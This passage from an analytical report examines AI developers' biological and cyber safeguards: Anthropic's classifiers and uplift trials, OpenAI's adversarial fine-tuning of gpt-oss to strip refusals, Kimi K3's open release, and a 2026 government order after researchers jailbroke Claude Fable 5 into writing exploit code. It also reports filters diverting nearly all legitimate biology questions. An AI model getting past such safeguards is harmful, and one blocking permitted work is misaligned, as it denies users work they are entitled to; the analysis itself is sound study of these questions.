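An earlier version of the classifiers held up fairly well in a public challenge about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past them on one question, only four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. GAO's investigators later got plans from four chatbots in under 12 hours, but the investigators asked about a homemade bomb and the electrical grid, which these classifiers were not meant to cover.

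Filters of this kind also block harmless questions. Anthropic called such errors inevitable and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but it published no error rate for Opus 4. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will probably block many more harmless questions than dangerous ones.

The restrictions became much more burdensome for users with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable Claude model instead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic admits it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the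 filters improved.

In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut diverted questions by about 85% in the company's own tests. People asking about symptoms or test results benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. These subjects are hard to separate from weapons work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

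Anthropic's remedy is trusted access, which exempts vetted organisations from some of the filters under ASL-3. It now also runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive versions of several models. In 2025 it offered exemptions to organisations it had an established relationship with. That suits a large drug company, but a student or a small laboratory in a poor country may have no such relationship and no easy way to form one.

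### Anthropic's later trials with trained biologists

The Opus 4 trial looked at people with little relevant training. For later models, Anthropic has mostly tested biologists with doctorates, partly because the company also has a higher threshold, which covers help to well-resourced teams and states. It asked the biologists to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a hard-to-make virus. Deloitte designed the task, which had 18 points at which an error would make the protocol fail.

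Before the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic named two results it would treat as an important signal: an uplift of more than 2 times over people with only the internet, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures among people using the model. The uplift was 1.97 times, and the average was 5.8 critical failures.

| Model | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Uplift in score |
|---|---|---|
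| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.57 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.36 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 1.97 |

With only ten people using the model and eleven in the control group, the trial was too small for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. An average score one percentage point higher would have closed the gap. The trend is better evidence than any single figure, though Opus 4.5's group had four days and Opus 4's had two. The extra time seems to have helped the control group too, so the rise in uplift from 1.82 to 1.97 understates how much the protocols improved.

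Anthropic reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that people using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures. Published summaries of the scores conflict. One gives an average of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, while *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the card, puts the control group at 0.27. The uplift was therefore about 1.7 or 2.4 times, depending on which summary is right. The control group had only six people, so even the correct figure would be rough.

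In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates spent up to 16 hours using Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model tended to build on a user's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. More than a dozen specialists who questioned the model directly found that it saved them time, especially in fields they knew less well. One cautioned that people may fail to spot errors outside their own field.

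Written protocols have the same limits here as in the RAND and OpenAI trials. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be far from a working virus. But the results suggest that trained people now get some benefit from these models, a benefit that trials with beginners would miss.

Anthropic's statements have also become firmer. In April 2026 it still found it hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower threshold. In June, in the system card for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. The case for restricting Fable 5 therefore rests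 on a finding that it could provide uplift, rather than on an inability to rule uplift out, as with Opus 4.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the product "High" for biological and chemical risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence the product could do this and described the rating as a precaution. A month later, it also rated GPT-5 High as a precaution.

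Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, and OpenAI against those available in 2021. A fixed baseline prevents small increases in danger from adding up unnoticed, as they could if each model were compared only with the last. But it also counts help that attackers can now get from another company's chatbot, which restricting Claude or ChatGPT does not prevent.

OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before a "High" model is released. A "Critical" model, which could help an expert create a dangerous new kind of threat, must have safeguards during development. OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

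Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The version in force in April 2026 has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19 (CB-2). Anthropic applies strong classifiers and controlled exemptions to models that may have reached CB-1. It now judges the overall risk in published reports, and may spend less effort on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold if the model already has the safeguards for that level. This is practical, but the commitment is vaguer and so harder for outsiders to check.

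### The precautionary argument

Both companies reasoned that nobody can rule out serious uplift, that the harm could be vast, and that the drawbacks of restricting the model are small by comparison. Each of these claims can be disputed.

A developer that restricts its models until it can rule out uplift may end up restricting every model forever, because nobody can prove the absence of uplift. The evidence of danger was also thin when Anthropic and OpenAI acted. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in method. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for more rigorous research.

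But weak studies can't show that a model is safe any more than they can show that it is dangerous. Even Active Site's much larger trial would probably have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic's rule also didn't lead it to restrict every model, since Sonnet 4 went through the same tests and was released without ASL-3 protections. There is more reason to worry that the restrictions will become permanent. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might remove Opus 4's protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary, yet its top models have had protections at least as strong ever since. Those models have also kept improving, however, so the continued protections are not a sign of overcaution.

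Kaplan supported the claim about vast harm by comparing the 10 or 100 people whom most terrorists might kill with the millions who died of COVID-19. But the benefit of restricting a model depends on the probability of such a disaster as well as its size. If a restriction lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people by one in 100,000, it saves 100 lives a year on average. If it lowers the chance by only one in ten million, it saves one. No trial has come close to measuring such probabilities, and a sceptic can point out that every plan in Opus 4's trial contained critical failures.

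This objection shows that the benefit is uncertain, but not that it is small. Righetti's rough estimate was 12,000 extra deaths a year.

How much harm a restriction does depends on what the developer blocks. Opus 4's filters targeted a narrow class of content, so most users probably never noticed them. Fable 5's filters initially kept nearly all biologists from using the model for their work. If a new drug would save 10,000 people a year, a four-day delay would lead to about 110 deaths, more than the 100 that the restriction prevented in the first invented example. Anthropic accepts that such harms must be weighed against the benefits, and in its 2025 safeguards report it rejected extreme measures whose drawbacks would be out of proportion to their benefits.

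Sending blocked questions to a weaker model reduces the burden on users, because they still get an answer. Developers can also loosen a filter when they learn more, as Anthropic did within about two months, but nobody can undo an epidemic. The argument for restricting Opus 4 is therefore strong even if the chance of serious uplift was small. The argument for restricting Fable 5 needs much better evidence of danger, because the restriction is much more burdensome. Anthropic says it has such evidence but has published only part of it.

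### Developers who test themselves

Anthropic chose the threshold, designed or commissioned the tests, and decided what the results meant. No regulator checked whether the company had followed its policy, and Perrigo noted that breaking it carried no penalty beyond a damaged reputation. *Guardrails Under Test* similarly objects that developers across the industry measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and need not publish the results.

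The change of standard between Anthropic's trials illustrates the problem. For Opus 4.5, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would have been an important signal. Mythos Preview's users averaged 4.3, which would have met that threshold, but Anthropic had by then lowered it to 1.8. Anthropic had respectable reasons for the change: it had warned that it might revise the figure, a protocol with even one critical failure would probably not work, and it had begun using this trial to study known weapons, for which Mythos Preview already had safeguards. Still, an outside body would have had less of a stake in where the threshold was set.

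Deloitte graded Opus 4's trial, and British and American government institutes have tested Anthropic's models or advised on the risks. Anthropic has published more than most of its rivals. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven companies, credited only Anthropic with such a trial, though it apparently left out OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4. But others cannot repeat the work from what Anthropic has published. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's conclusion about a later model depended mostly on experts questioning the model and judging its answers. Another team could judge the same conversations differently.

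Some people also suspect that warnings double as advertising, because a company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers and investors that it is very capable. Anthropic's explanation of Fable 5's filters, for example, says that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. *Guardrails Under Test* adds that companies would stop or agree to slow down if they really believed a catastrophe was coming, so either they exaggerate the risk or competition has overridden their judgement. Amodei did tell the Senate in 2023 that he would accept safety tests that slowed AI considerably, but it is easier for a company to accept tests that apply to everyone than to stop alone.

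The cost of the safeguards is some evidence that the company's warnings are sincere. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning about Fable 5 without turning away biologists, who are valuable customers. The Opus 4 decision is weaker evidence because it cost so little. A warning can be true even if it brings in business, and independent trials with access to the unrestricted models would do more to establish whether these warnings are true than any argument about motives.

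### Why ordinary bombs fall below the thresholds

Kaplan's example of a terrorist ASL-3 should stop was "someone like Timothy McVeigh", who might use AI to make a far more destructive weapon. McVeigh killed 168 people in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing with a homemade truck bomb. A request to Claude for help with that kind of bomb would fall outside CBRN-3, so any refusal would have to come from the ordinary safeguards.

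The omission is deliberate, because Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophes, which it describes as events that could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kaplan said the company was trying to block only the most pernicious biological weapons. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own for the policy, because it prioritized biology.

Terrorism researchers object that this leaves out most of what terrorists do. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compared the risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none treats terrorism as a separate risk area. OpenAI's mentions terrorists only as possible users of CBRN weapons. Governments have left the same gap. The EU's code of practice for advanced models lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not terrorism. A bill in the US Congress would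 require yearly assessments of terrorists' use of AI but place no duties on developers.

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category before each release. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that money and attention go to improbable disasters while people are already dying in attacks that involved chatbots. The group's tracker does not show that chatbots caused any of the deaths it lists, but the complaint does not depend on those deaths, because a small gain for many ordinary attackers can matter as much as a tiny chance of an epidemic. If AI made groups that kill 2,000 people a year 5% more deadly, 100 more people would die each year, as many as the hypothetical restriction on biology saved.

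The better defence of the thresholds is that heavy restrictions would do less against ordinary attacks, for the same reasons that monitoring users was a better response to Tumbler Ridge than withholding ChatGPT. All three companies already forbid terrorist use, so they have grounds to close accounts.

This is a good reason not to withhold a model over its knowledge of explosives, but it doesn't justify failing to measure how much the model helps. GAO's test included no comparison with a search engine. A developer could run that comparison and publish the result without promising to restrict anything. Heath, who has worked as a tester for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company in this field, recommends regular exercises focused on terrorism and a shared system for developers and governments to exchange evidence of misuse. He would gain from more such work, but the developers' own frameworks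 give them little reason to do it.

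## gpt-oss and Kimi K3: publishing models that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's filters two months after launch because the model runs on computers the company controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer enforce its safeguards, monitor users or recall the copies, so it has to decide once whether to publish, before release, when the evidence is usually weak.

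In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models called gpt-oss, after testing how dangerous an attacker could make them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a far more capable model, with no discussion of weapons in its launch documents. By then researchers had been arguing for years about how to measure the risk of open weights.

### A warning in 2023 and its critics

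Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, describe an event at MIT where 17 people spent one to three hours finding out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology. They could search the web, and they questioned both Meta's standard version of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight model, and a version without safeguards. The researchers told participants to state a murderous purpose openly, so that the standard version would refuse as reliably as a future model with perfect safeguards.

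The standard version refused almost every such request, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant collected enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. Participants lost a lot of time to references the models had invented. Gopal and colleagues estimated that removing the safeguards had cost about $200, while training the original model had cost millions. They concluded that publishing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were.

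The same people questioned both versions, so the study clearly shows the effect of the safeguards. But no group used the web alone, so the study can't show how much either version added to a web search. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that a chatbot makes it easier to understand and makes a plan seem feasible, which affects what people do. That is plausible, but testing it would have required a control group with only web access.

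Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what closed models and existing technology such as web search already make possible. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
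4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the Gopal study lacked four of the six steps, including the estimate of existing risk and the evidence of added risk. Five of the six other studies they examined, on subjects from phishing to disinformation, were also incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

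The framework does not always favour openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it, they rated the marginal risk as low for finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. On biology, they cited the RAND and OpenAI trials, which were too small to show that the marginal risk was low.

Kapoor and colleagues expect people who say that open models are dangerous to provide evidence, while under Anthropic's policy the developer should provide evidence of safety. The first approach works well when a developer can withdraw a product that turns out to be harmful. Developers can't withdraw open weights, which is a reason to wait for better evidence before publishing them. Waiting also has drawbacks, because researchers need fixed copies of models to repeat each other's experiments, and hospitals may want a model that never sends patient data to another company. A biologist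 whose questions Fable 5's filters blocked could also use an open model instead.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) mentions another common argument for openness, that more people can examine the models and find their weaknesses. This argument is stronger for software than for biology, because a programmer who uses an open model to find a software flaw can often fix it within days, while a biologist who finds a dangerous possibility may have no quick defence.

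### OpenAI plays the attacker

On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone gpt-oss to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the weights once they were published. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions about biology: whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and whether publishing that model would significantly advance what open models could do.

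In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused, which is weak evidence of the risk from a model that anyone can alter.

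On a written test about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. This weakness matters because beginners in Active Site's trial often needed help working out what had gone wrong.

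OpenAI then compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had rated below High. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others. The two scored about the same on average across four tests from SecureBio. The altered gpt-oss generally beat other open models, though often by a small margin. It scored three to five points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests when both could browse the web. On most of the tests, another open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as it was before the extra training.

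OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High, and the company published gpt-oss on 5 August. OpenAI justified the decision by arguing that even the worst version was below the danger level and that attackers could already download something nearly as good. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they gave this marginal comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do so little after publication.

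The absolute argument left little room for error. OpenAI already expected some of o3's successors to reach High, so an altered gpt-oss at about o3's level was close to that threshold. OpenAI's attempt may also have fallen short of what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. Attackers can also use methods invented after 2025, because the files will still be available. The study tested only the model, so it did not measure how much the model would help a person.

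The comparison used for the marginal argument made gpt-oss look worse than it was, because OpenAI gave the rival models no extra training and their worst versions might have matched the worst version of gpt-oss. But the comparison also left out ease of use. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end chip, while DeepSeek R1 is several times bigger. Two models with equal scores can pose different risks if many more people can run one of them privately. Wallace and colleagues mention this possibility but did not measure it.

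OpenAI also tried a protection that an attacker cannot simply switch off. It removed about half of the text that came from several biology collections in the training data. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut. Removing half may be too little, because a model can learn much of the same material from the rest.

On this evidence, publishing gpt-oss was reasonable. Attackers would still have had similar models if OpenAI had withheld it, and OpenAI had made a serious attempt to find evidence that releasing it was too dangerous.

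### What Moonshot disclosed about Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot AI said in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among those it tested.

The post lists three limitations, none of them related to misuse: K3 can become unstable if software loses the record of its earlier reasoning, it sometimes makes unexpected decisions for the user, and it is less pleasant to use than the two leading models. The model card, also called *Kimi K3*, has no safety section. It gives refusal figures for a coding test that includes security tasks, but only for rival models. Fable 5, for example, refused one of the 80 tasks and passed 13 to a weaker model. Neither document reports a test of whether K3 could help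 someone make a biological weapon or plan a bombing.

Such omissions are common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveyed the technical reports and model cards of popular open models. Several, including the report on GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.AI, mentioned none of the safety techniques the survey checked for.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that leading Chinese models, including K3, lack guardrails. But *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a rival open model, gives K3 an average of 0.975 out of 1 for safety in longer conversations and a 96% refusal rate on a set of questions about safety in the United Arab Emirates. K3 evidently refuses many harmful requests, but these scores describe only the version that Moonshot published, the same weakness that Wallace and colleagues had found in earlier safety reports.

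K3's size gives some protection. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips, so few attackers could run it at home. Most would have to rent computers or use a company that hosts the model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these hosts could help monitor use. But a user who dislikes one host's rules can choose another, and no host sees all the traffic.

### What the British and American institutes measured

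The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights. They tested only its hacking ability and released the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Best US models (closed) |
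|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a simulated 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on a test of exploiting software flaws | 24% | 32% | higher |
| Flaws exploited to take full control, out of 41 | not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 finished the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so success there does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

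The assessment did not cover biology, chemistry or planning a physical attack. Hacking results are a poor substitute for tests in those areas, and AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from a similar comparison.

As a rough guess, K3 was probably at least as capable in biology as Claude Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic added its biological filters. Opus 4 was released 14 months before K3's weights, and according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, open models in general are four to eight months behind closed ones. The guess assumes that K3 was not much further behind in biology than open models usually are. The report also found that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts on tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting. Anthropic had been unwilling to release Opus 4 without the filters, but only as a precaution, so the comparison does not show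 that K3 is dangerous.

### How small steps add up

The marginal argument has a weakness even if the tests are good, because each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Developers might agree never to publish a model that gives attackers over 10% more help than the best open model already available. If every release uses the full allowance, the help after n releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original amount. After 11 releases it is 2.9 times as great, above the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as the limit of acceptable uplift in the Opus 4 trial. After 17 releases it passes 5, the level Anthropic considered worrying. Help can reach that level without any developer breaking the rule, and no single release can be identified as the cause.

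The baseline has moved quickly in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that in June 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. K3 did moderately better the next month. By November Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found about equal to a closed model released in June. A developer who compared a new model with K3.1 Pro could now call its hacking ability marginal even if that ability was large.

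The baseline also depends on the least careful developer. If one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, every other company can truthfully say that its model adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because it could reach high or critical levels over a series of releases without any clear jump.

An absolute limit solves this only if most developers accept it. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss on principle, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 would still have been available, and the public would have lost the benefits of gpt-oss for little gain in safety. The marginal argument is therefore good advice for one developer acting alone, though it would be a bad rule for all developers to follow.

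In 2023, Gopal and colleagues proposed legally requiring developers who release weights to carry insurance and to pay for any catastrophe their models contribute to, if it exceeds a set level of deaths or damage. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that the attacker would otherwise have used a similar model. But insurers would have to price a risk that no trial has measured, and a US court might struggle to collect from a Chinese company.

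*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends repeating the comparison when circumstances change, since users can make a model more capable after release. The weights can't be recalled, but new test results could alert police and DNA suppliers, and show the next developer that the baseline has become dangerous.

### What a closed developer's restriction still achieves

When open models follow a few months behind, restricting a closed model mainly delays attackers' access to the same capabilities. Suppose unrestricted access to the latest models would cause 1,000 extra deaths a year, and that this figure grows by 1,000 every year. If open models always match the closed models of six months earlier, restricting the closed models saves about 500 lives a year. That number stays the same as the danger grows, so it falls from half of the total at the start to a tenth once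 the total reaches 5,000.

The delay is more useful if defenders use it to prepare. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as time for organisations to strengthen their systems before similar tools become available without safeguards. Four to eight months is much less useful against a pandemic. Developing and distributing COVID-19 vaccines took more than a year, as Gopal and colleagues note, and defenders might not know which disease to prepare for.

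Restrictions on popular chatbots can also help for reasons other than the gap between models. Most of the plotters in the recorded cases used well-known services, even when open models were available. Someone acting in a sudden rage may never look for an alternative, so the company can still monitor the conversation. A patient attacker with technical help is much more likely to switch.

Open releases can also lead companies to loosen their own restrictions. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model. The argument is again about marginal risk, since a filter that inconveniences biologists gives less protection once attackers can download an equivalent model. But a company that follows this reasoning would let its safety policy depend on its least careful competitor.

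Open developers may instead try to leave dangerous abilities out of their models, since restoring a missing ability is harder than removing a model's refusals. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Yet AISI found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5 in three simulated networks and refused none of the tasks, though it may have been even better at hacking before Moonshot's changes.

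*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's policy of restricting access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. The American government was considering restrictions on Chinese models after K3 appeared. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips such models run on, told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to Just Security. Restrictions on American businesses might reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers, but a terrorist could ignore the restrictions. Moonshot cannot switch off K3 as a company can switch off a closed model, so a government order could prevent only Moonshot's next release.

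## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: restricted release and a government order

On 12 June 2026, six weeks before Moonshot published K3's weights, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The dispute was about hacking, and there is little sign that terrorism had anything to do with it. But some of Fable 5's filters were added because of fears about biological weapons, and the two concerns are easy to confuse.

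### Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

The restrictions began in April 2026 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card without putting the model on sale, which it had never done before. It gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The members included Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 organisations beyond the launch partners, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

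Anthropic said it eventually wanted everyone to have models of this class, but first needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers. The software developer Willison found the security risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

A head start helps defenders more against hacking than against a biological attack, because software flaws can be fixed permanently. Biology also had little visible influence on the April decision, since Glasswing was about software.

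### Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a few

By June, Anthropic considered its safeguards strong enough for a public release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different filters. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity filters.

Anthropic reported that the filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. That average doesn't show how unevenly the interruptions were spread among users. If biologists accounted for one session in 50 and the filters interrupted all of their sessions, that would add only two percentage points to the average.

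Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two main filters. It feared that the model would make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and it expected people who could profit from them to try hard to get past the safeguards. On biology, it had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to weapons, but was "no longer certain" that this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised programs at a design task from gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained it to do this. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test is evidence of what the model can do, but it does not measure how much the model would help an attacker.

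Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. They found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could catch anyone using them, and it began keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days to help it do so.

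### The order of 12 June

The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. It gave no details of the danger.

Under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States access to a controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic would therefore have had to know every user's nationality to apply the order only to foreigners. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, so it suspended access worldwide. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls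 on a particular frontier model for national security.

Accounts differ on what prompted the order. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* linked it to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic later said the government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. According to Steptoe, Axios also reported that Amazon had warned the White House and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with senior officials. The Amazon explanation has better support, though officials may have considered both.

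The government explained much less in public than Anthropic did. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He said the aim was to ensure "alignment across the US Government" and strengthen American leadership in AI, which does not explain what the danger had been. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the order and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

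### What the Amazon researchers had found

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If these results are right, the order did not stop anyone from getting the ability the researchers had demonstrated, because a foreign hacker could use Kimi.

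The comparison was useful, but it covered only the examples in the report, not everything the method might have unlocked. A method that gets a model to do one harmless thing might also get it to do dangerous things that weaker models cannot. Anthropic says this method did not, and that it unlocked only low-risk requests that the filters block as a precaution. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis.

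Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. That would be true if the government applied the same standard to every model. But a weakness in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable, and Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as the world's strongest model for cybersecurity. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted the irony that a company which had spent months warning about such models now had to argue that existing ones could do similar things. The two positions are compatible, because the warnings were about the model without safeguards, while the later argument was about what one method had extracted from it with safeguards in place.

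Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the blanket restriction "highly questionable" and the rule about foreigners inside the United States "just absurd". A group of security leaders headed by Alex Stamos asked the administration in an open letter to lift the controls. They said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it. They were right about the loss to defenders, but their claim about the risk was less certain because the government had not said publicly what it knew.

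### The return of both models

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that CAISI, the government's testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

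Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It promised to work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard. These commitments may have been conditions for lifting the controls, but Anthropic did not describe them that way and Lutnick did not mention them in his post.

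With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a way to rate jailbreaks by severity. The proposal has four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find the method

The first measure is close to uplift. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two measures. An agreed scale would have given the company and the government specific scores to argue about in June, especially if someone other than the developer had done the scoring.

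### Whether fear of terrorism played a part

Anthropic did not mention terrorism when it announced, suspended or restored Fable 5. When it discussed hacking, it described attackers who could make money from it. Terrorists could also try a cyberattack, though nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to them. Anthropic's example of the most severe kind of jailbreak was one that someone was using to devastate power grids or banks, and one of GAO's two scenarios was an attack on the electrical grid. But the known facts of the Fable dispute concern ordinary software flaws.

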